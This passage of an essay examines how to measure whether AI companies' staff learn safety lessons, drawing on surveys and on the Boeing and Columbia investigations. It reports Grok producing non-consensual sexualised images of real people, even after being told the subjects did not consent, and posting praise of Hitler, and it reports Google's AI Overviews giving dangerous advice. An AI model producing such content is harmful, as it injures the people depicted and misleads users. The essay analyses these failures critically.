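Other industries use more specific questions. *Safety climate* is how much priority employees currently think their organisation gives to safety, which is easier to ask about than the unspoken assumptions of a safety culture. The 50-item Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire includes items on whether managers look for causes or for guilty people after an accident, and whether fear of punishment discourages workers from reporting near misses. It would be useful to have an xAI engineer's answers to those items from after the South Africa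 episode, when the company blamed an unnamed employee.

Researchers have validated this questionnaire by checking whether related items produce consistent answers and whether the scores fit other information about safety. They would have to repeat some of this work for AI companies, because a chatbot's failure usually hurts someone outside the company, unlike a building-site accident, which usually hurts a worker who knows about it at once.

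### A survey that could detect learning

To find out whether staff learned anything from their leaders' reaction to a failure, researchers would need survey answers from before the failure. Nobody knows when a failure will happen, so the survey has to run continuously. In most of Gallup's surveys of American workers between 2023 and early 2026, for example, 3% to 4% thought technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Because that figure has been so steady, a sudden jump to 10% would be easy to notice.

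Asking people afterwards how they used to feel is a poor substitute for asking them at the time. In a 2026 survey, METR asked people to estimate how much AI was adding to the value of their work and how much it had added a year earlier. They estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 1.3 in March 2025, but METR has some doubts about the size of these estimates. An employee who is furious with the chief executive in July may likewise remember being happier in May than they were.

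A very long gap between surveys makes it hard to tell what caused a change. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) presents a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators as a follow-up to a 2005 survey about silence in health care. Hospitals changed so much in those 21 years that nobody could trace a difference between the surveys to one manager's response to one accident.

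For an AI company, researchers could draw a random sample from the staff list every three months and ask whether an engineer who delayed a launch over safety would damage their career. They would put the same question to staff at a similar company, which faces the same job market and reads the same news about AI. Suppose that a chatbot then fails at company A, and its chief executive makes fun of an employee who had warned about it. These results are invented:

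| Staff who think delaying a launch is safe for a career | Before the failure | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Company B | 68% | 62% | 66% |

Two weeks after the failure, the share has fallen by 20 points at company A. It has also fallen by 6 points at company B, where nobody was mocked, so only about 14 points need an explanation specific to company A. After six months this difference is still 13 points, so the change has lasted. A burst of angry Slack messages could not show that.

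The samples would need to be reasonably large. If 100 people answer in each round, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two rounds at the same company. With 400 people, that falls to about 7 points. Comparing changes at two companies requires even larger samples, because chance affects both.

The table still can't separate the effect of the chief executive's mockery from the effects of the failure itself or of layoffs at company A in the same month. To help separate them, the researchers could randomly divide the sample into small groups and survey a different group each day. At xAI, four days passed between Grok's worst posts in July 2025 and the company's full apology. A group surveyed that Friday would have known about the posts and Musk's joke, while a group surveyed that Sunday could also have read the apology. If their answers differed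 by more than chance would explain, the apology would be a likely cause, unless something else happened that Saturday.

The researchers should also follow some of the same people throughout, including those who leave, so that they don't mistake resignations for learning.

Researchers would also need to ask what each person had heard and from whom. A few open questions would help, because a respondent might mention a cancelled project or a colleague's promotion that the researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

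Accident investigators in aviation and other fields also survey staff, but they can compare the answers with records of what people did. Researchers studying AI labs would need such records too, because an engineer may sincerely say in a survey that it is safe to delay a launch and still never delay one.

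## Checking employees' accounts against later conduct and fuller investigations

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's review records, but they can compare what its leaders promised after one failure with what the company had done by the next. If staff learned something from the first failure, or from how leaders responded to it, their work may change. xAI and Google both made promises that outsiders can check.

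### xAI's promises of May 2025

After Grok brought "white genocide" into unrelated conversations, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers, VentureBeat reported.

xAI kept the promise to publish. The prompts it posted that week told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to Newsday. Over the July 4 weekend, the line about "politically incorrect" claims appeared in the public version, as Czopek noted. After Grok praised Hitler, people noticed that xAI had deleted the line, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* xAI was still posting changes in mid-July, when Willison (2025) linked to one. The record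 has been useful to reporters. The New York Times used old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and put 41 political questions to them, The Decoder reported.

But publishing a bad instruction doesn't stop it from taking effect. In July, people had only a few days, most of them over a holiday weekend, to object to the new line before the worst posts appeared, and xAI had not promised to act on objections.

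It is harder to tell whether the extra checks worked. xAI blamed the July posts on an update to code separate from the language model, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update revived old instructions, including one not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. If this is right, the instructions may have reached Grok without anyone editing its prompt, and even a perfect review of prompt changes could have missed them. The July failure therefore doesn't prove that staff ignored the new rule. The revived text also contained the lines on scepticism and authority that xAI had published in May, so somebody there had presumably once approved those lines.

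Before xAI's full explanation came out, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget that a change in Grok's training was more likely to be responsible than the deleted line. Separate teams may edit the prompts, maintain the surrounding code and train the model, so an outsider who doesn't know the cause can't tell which team's habits to examine.

The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed bad answers on the morning of 8 July and switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 that afternoon. In May, xAI had promised that somebody would be watching overnight. Perhaps nobody was, or perhaps there was little to see before morning. In its explanation, xAI says that technical staff monitor Grok but not whether they do so around the clock. It also describes extensive tests before any change goes live but doesn't explain how this change got past them.

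xAI wrote that it had since added "pre-release processes". That same month it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that is standard in the industry, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Grok 4's instructions also allowed "politically incorrect statements", although xAI had just removed that permission from Grok 3, as The Decoder pointed out. xAI's engineers may have tested Grok 4 thoroughly, but the company published no safety report from which outsiders could check.

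### The sexualised images

The flood of sexualised images that winter looks less like a repeated mistake. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, the February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, traces it to decisions xAI began making in the spring of 2025, at about the time it made its promises on prompts. The company asked staff who train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. Two former employees confirmed receiving it, and the Post obtained a copy. xAI had earlier advised several teams to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had changed that advice by the summer. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok obeyed about 90% of requests to undress someone.

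Meanwhile, in meeting after meeting, Musk was promoting a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. An AI tutor who signed the waiver and heard about the measure could have learned a lot about what xAI rewarded, but not from how its leaders reacted to a failure.

Some staff at X did object. According to KEYT, The Information reported in November 2025 that staff feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal images, and that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. The warnings are evidence that not everyone at X had learned to keep quiet by then. They did not prevent the scandal, but that is better evidence about the managers who received them and how the companies were organised than about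 what other employees believed.

The Post reported that three senior people who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December. They may be Norman Mu and the two colleagues who DEV Community said left in February. If the Post's date is right, they decided to leave before the worst of the flood, so the scandal can't have been their reason, though the plans for the tool might have been.

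The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted on X about its place in the app charts. Leaders who saw those download figures had a commercial reason to delay restrictions, whatever their engineers had learned in July.

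Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported xAI's mid-January announcement that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and still got such pictures, even after warning it that the subjects did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

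In June 2026, WIRED again found sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's chatbot refused the prompts that WIRED tried, so xAI's priorities are a likelier explanation for the fakes than technical difficulty. But the fakes don't show what xAI's engineers thought. If Musk or another manager set the priorities, the results would be the same whether the engineers agreed, had given up arguing or had never thought about it.

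X's risk reports don't help distinguish between these possibilities. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it produced under EU law, and that in one it had described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The employees who wrote that may have believed it or written what they thought their managers wanted.

### Google after Gemini

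Google's sequence is shorter and less well documented. In his February 2024 memo, Pichai promised better launch processes and more testing. He also wrote that giving people accurate and unbiased information had to be the approach for "all our products, including our emerging AI products", according to the full text in Bloomberg's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure*. About three months later, Google's AI Overviews told people to eat rocks.

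Google's two recorded actions were to stop Gemini from drawing people while it worked on the problem, and to make more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews after the bad answers spread. Both actions repaired products that had already failed, so they don't show whether the new launch process existed by May or whether anyone used it on AI Overviews.

If the process wasn't ready, the errors don't show how staff responded to it. If it was ready but the search team launched without it, some people had learned to treat Pichai's promise as optional. The team may also have followed every step and still missed the errors, since Reid told staff that testing would never find everything. A dated launch checklist for AI Overviews, with the names of those who approved it, would do much to show which of these happened.

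The two products also failed in different ways, so an engineer could have learned every lesson from the Gemini pictures and still not thought to check a search summary for advice about glue.

### Why neither sequence settles what staff learned

An AI company is fairly likely to have another public failure whether or not its staff have become more careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of one within three months is 60% if they have and 75% if they haven't. A second failure in that period then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of staff being no more careful. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of this before the failure should now put it at 56%.

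Growth in a product's use makes its failures even harder to interpret. If engineers halve the share of bad answers while ten times as many people use the product, the total number of bad answers will be five times as high.

An improvement is no easier to interpret. Suppose xAI's software now rejects any prompt change that a second engineer hasn't approved. Unauthorised changes would stop, but an engineer who thought in May that review was a waste of time would still think so. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI also advertised new safety jobs after the image scandal. New recruits could make Grok safer without changing the mind of anyone already there.

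A change in safety culture would show most clearly in work that the new rule doesn't cover. According to xAI, the July failure came from such work. If engineers had begun asking colleagues to check changes to the surrounding code too, on their own initiative, that would be good evidence that they had learned more from the May incident than the rule required. Only xAI has the records needed to check this.

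### Inside Boeing

Investigators with access can find out much more. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's leaders responded with many measures. The board created a permanent safety committee. The company launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, and extended its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, to the whole company. A 2020 law required a panel of outside experts to examine, among other things, whether such measures had produced a real commitment to safety.

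The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the results. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the experts received more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed over 100 procedures and policies, and reviewed responses to seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees at six sites or by video, from line workers to a board member.

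The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It observed a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. In the interviews and union surveys, many employees didn't know the purpose of the company's safety culture efforts. Boeing's documents named Speak Up as a preferred way to report problems, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their manager. The panel couldn't verify that managers recorded and resolved those reports. Some employees also hesitated to report problems because some managers who decided their staff's pay and promotion could investigate reports from within their own chain of command.

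More than 1,000 people at Boeing do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had helped. But some said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or they got new assignments they hadn't asked for. The only comparable first-hand accounts from Google or xAI are a handful of interviews and Devin Kim's lawsuit.

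The panel also looked at bonuses, as Schein would have advised. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022. An employee who knew that figure might have weighed it against the policy then in force, which included the words "we make safety our top priority".

The investigation also had weaknesses. Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees beforehand, and some panel members felt that employees treated the interviews as an audit. Non-disclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report. The panel seldom gave numbers more precise than "many" or "a majority" and didn't explain how it chose its interviewees, so readers can't calculate limits like those for the invented company survey. It acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative and advised Boeing to commission regular outside assessments.

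The panel left it to Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so the lack of "objective evidence" of a foundational commitment may mean that the commitment was missing or only that it was hard to document. Serious quality problems with Boeing's products also became public while the panel was working, and the panel wrote that they amplified its concerns. The FAA nevertheless accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

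### The Columbia board

The board that investigated the loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia in February 2003 could study individual decisions more closely. Its 13 members and their staff examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers wanted pictures to check for damage. During the flight, one of those engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting managers' decision not to request the pictures, but he never sent it. He later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

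An unsent email is about the best record an investigator can hope to find of a concern that someone kept to themselves. A survey or a reporter with leaked messages probably wouldn't have uncovered this one. In its August 2003 report, the board also compared the accident with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It concluded that NASA had still not fixed the institutional causes of the earlier disaster, despite 17 years of changes.

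The table sets both investigations against the five claims.

| Claim | Boeing panel | Columbia board |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders said X | Yes, from policies and board documents | Yes, from emails and records of meetings |
| Some staff reacted in way Y | Yes, from interviews and surveys | Yes, from emails and interviews |
| Y was common | Partly: "many" employees, but few figures | Only among engineers who worked on the foam strike |
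| The leaders' reaction caused Y | Partly: employees linked their fears to managers' powers, but there was no comparison group | Partly: Rocha gave his own reason for silence |
| Staff changed how they work, and the change lasted | No: it recorded habits in 2023, with no equivalent study from before the crashes | Partly: it found that reforms after Challenger had not fixed the underlying problems |

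On the fourth claim, the Boeing panel also blamed employees' confusion on the complexity and constant revision of the new safety documents. This confusion is a plausible, though probably unintended, effect of the leaders' response to the crashes. On the fifth, employees in every kind of job doubted that the safety management system would last. They may have become sceptical after watching earlier programmes fade, or they may always have been sceptical of such programmes.

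### Access to AI companies now

Nobody seems to have published a comparable investigation of an AI company. Two recent arrangements let someone observe from inside, but neither was designed to find out what staff believe.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an internal channel that lets certain employees anonymously report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Developers must also give the person who made the report monthly updates, which would have addressed one complaint at Boeing, where employees didn't always hear what happened to their reports. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks, so most of xAI's tutors would probably fall outside it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, had defined employees more broadly.

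Each company keeps the records of its own reporting channel. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often employees use these channels and what happens to their reports. When Transformer's article appeared in late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to doing so, and it wasn't clear whether Anthropic would. Another company, which Koch declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness.

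Usage figures would be useful but ambiguous. Ten reports a year could mean that a company has few dangers to report, or that its staff distrust the channel, as Boeing's staff distrusted Speak Up. OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, so some employees may prefer to tell a manager or nobody. These channels are also used to report dangers, so an engineer who had concluded from the chief executive's jokes that caution was bad for a career would have no particular reason to file a report about it.

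The other arrangement is the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan, who reports these deadlines, points out that there is none for the auditors to finish their work.

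None of these commitments mentions staff surveys, interviews or attitudes. An auditor with access to xAI's records could still check the company's promises. It could find out within days whether anyone had changed Grok's prompt without review since May 2025, and whether a monitoring team was on duty on the night of 7 July. It could also interview staff, if the company agreed.

Boeing's experience suggests that audits should check more than controls. In 2020 the FAA accepted that the safety management system at Boeing's commercial aircraft business met the intent of the agency's rules. An expert panel later agreed that the written procedures reflected the official frameworks, but many employees couldn't explain what the system was for. An auditor who checks only controls could likewise pass an AI company whose engineers had learned to keep their doubts to themselves.
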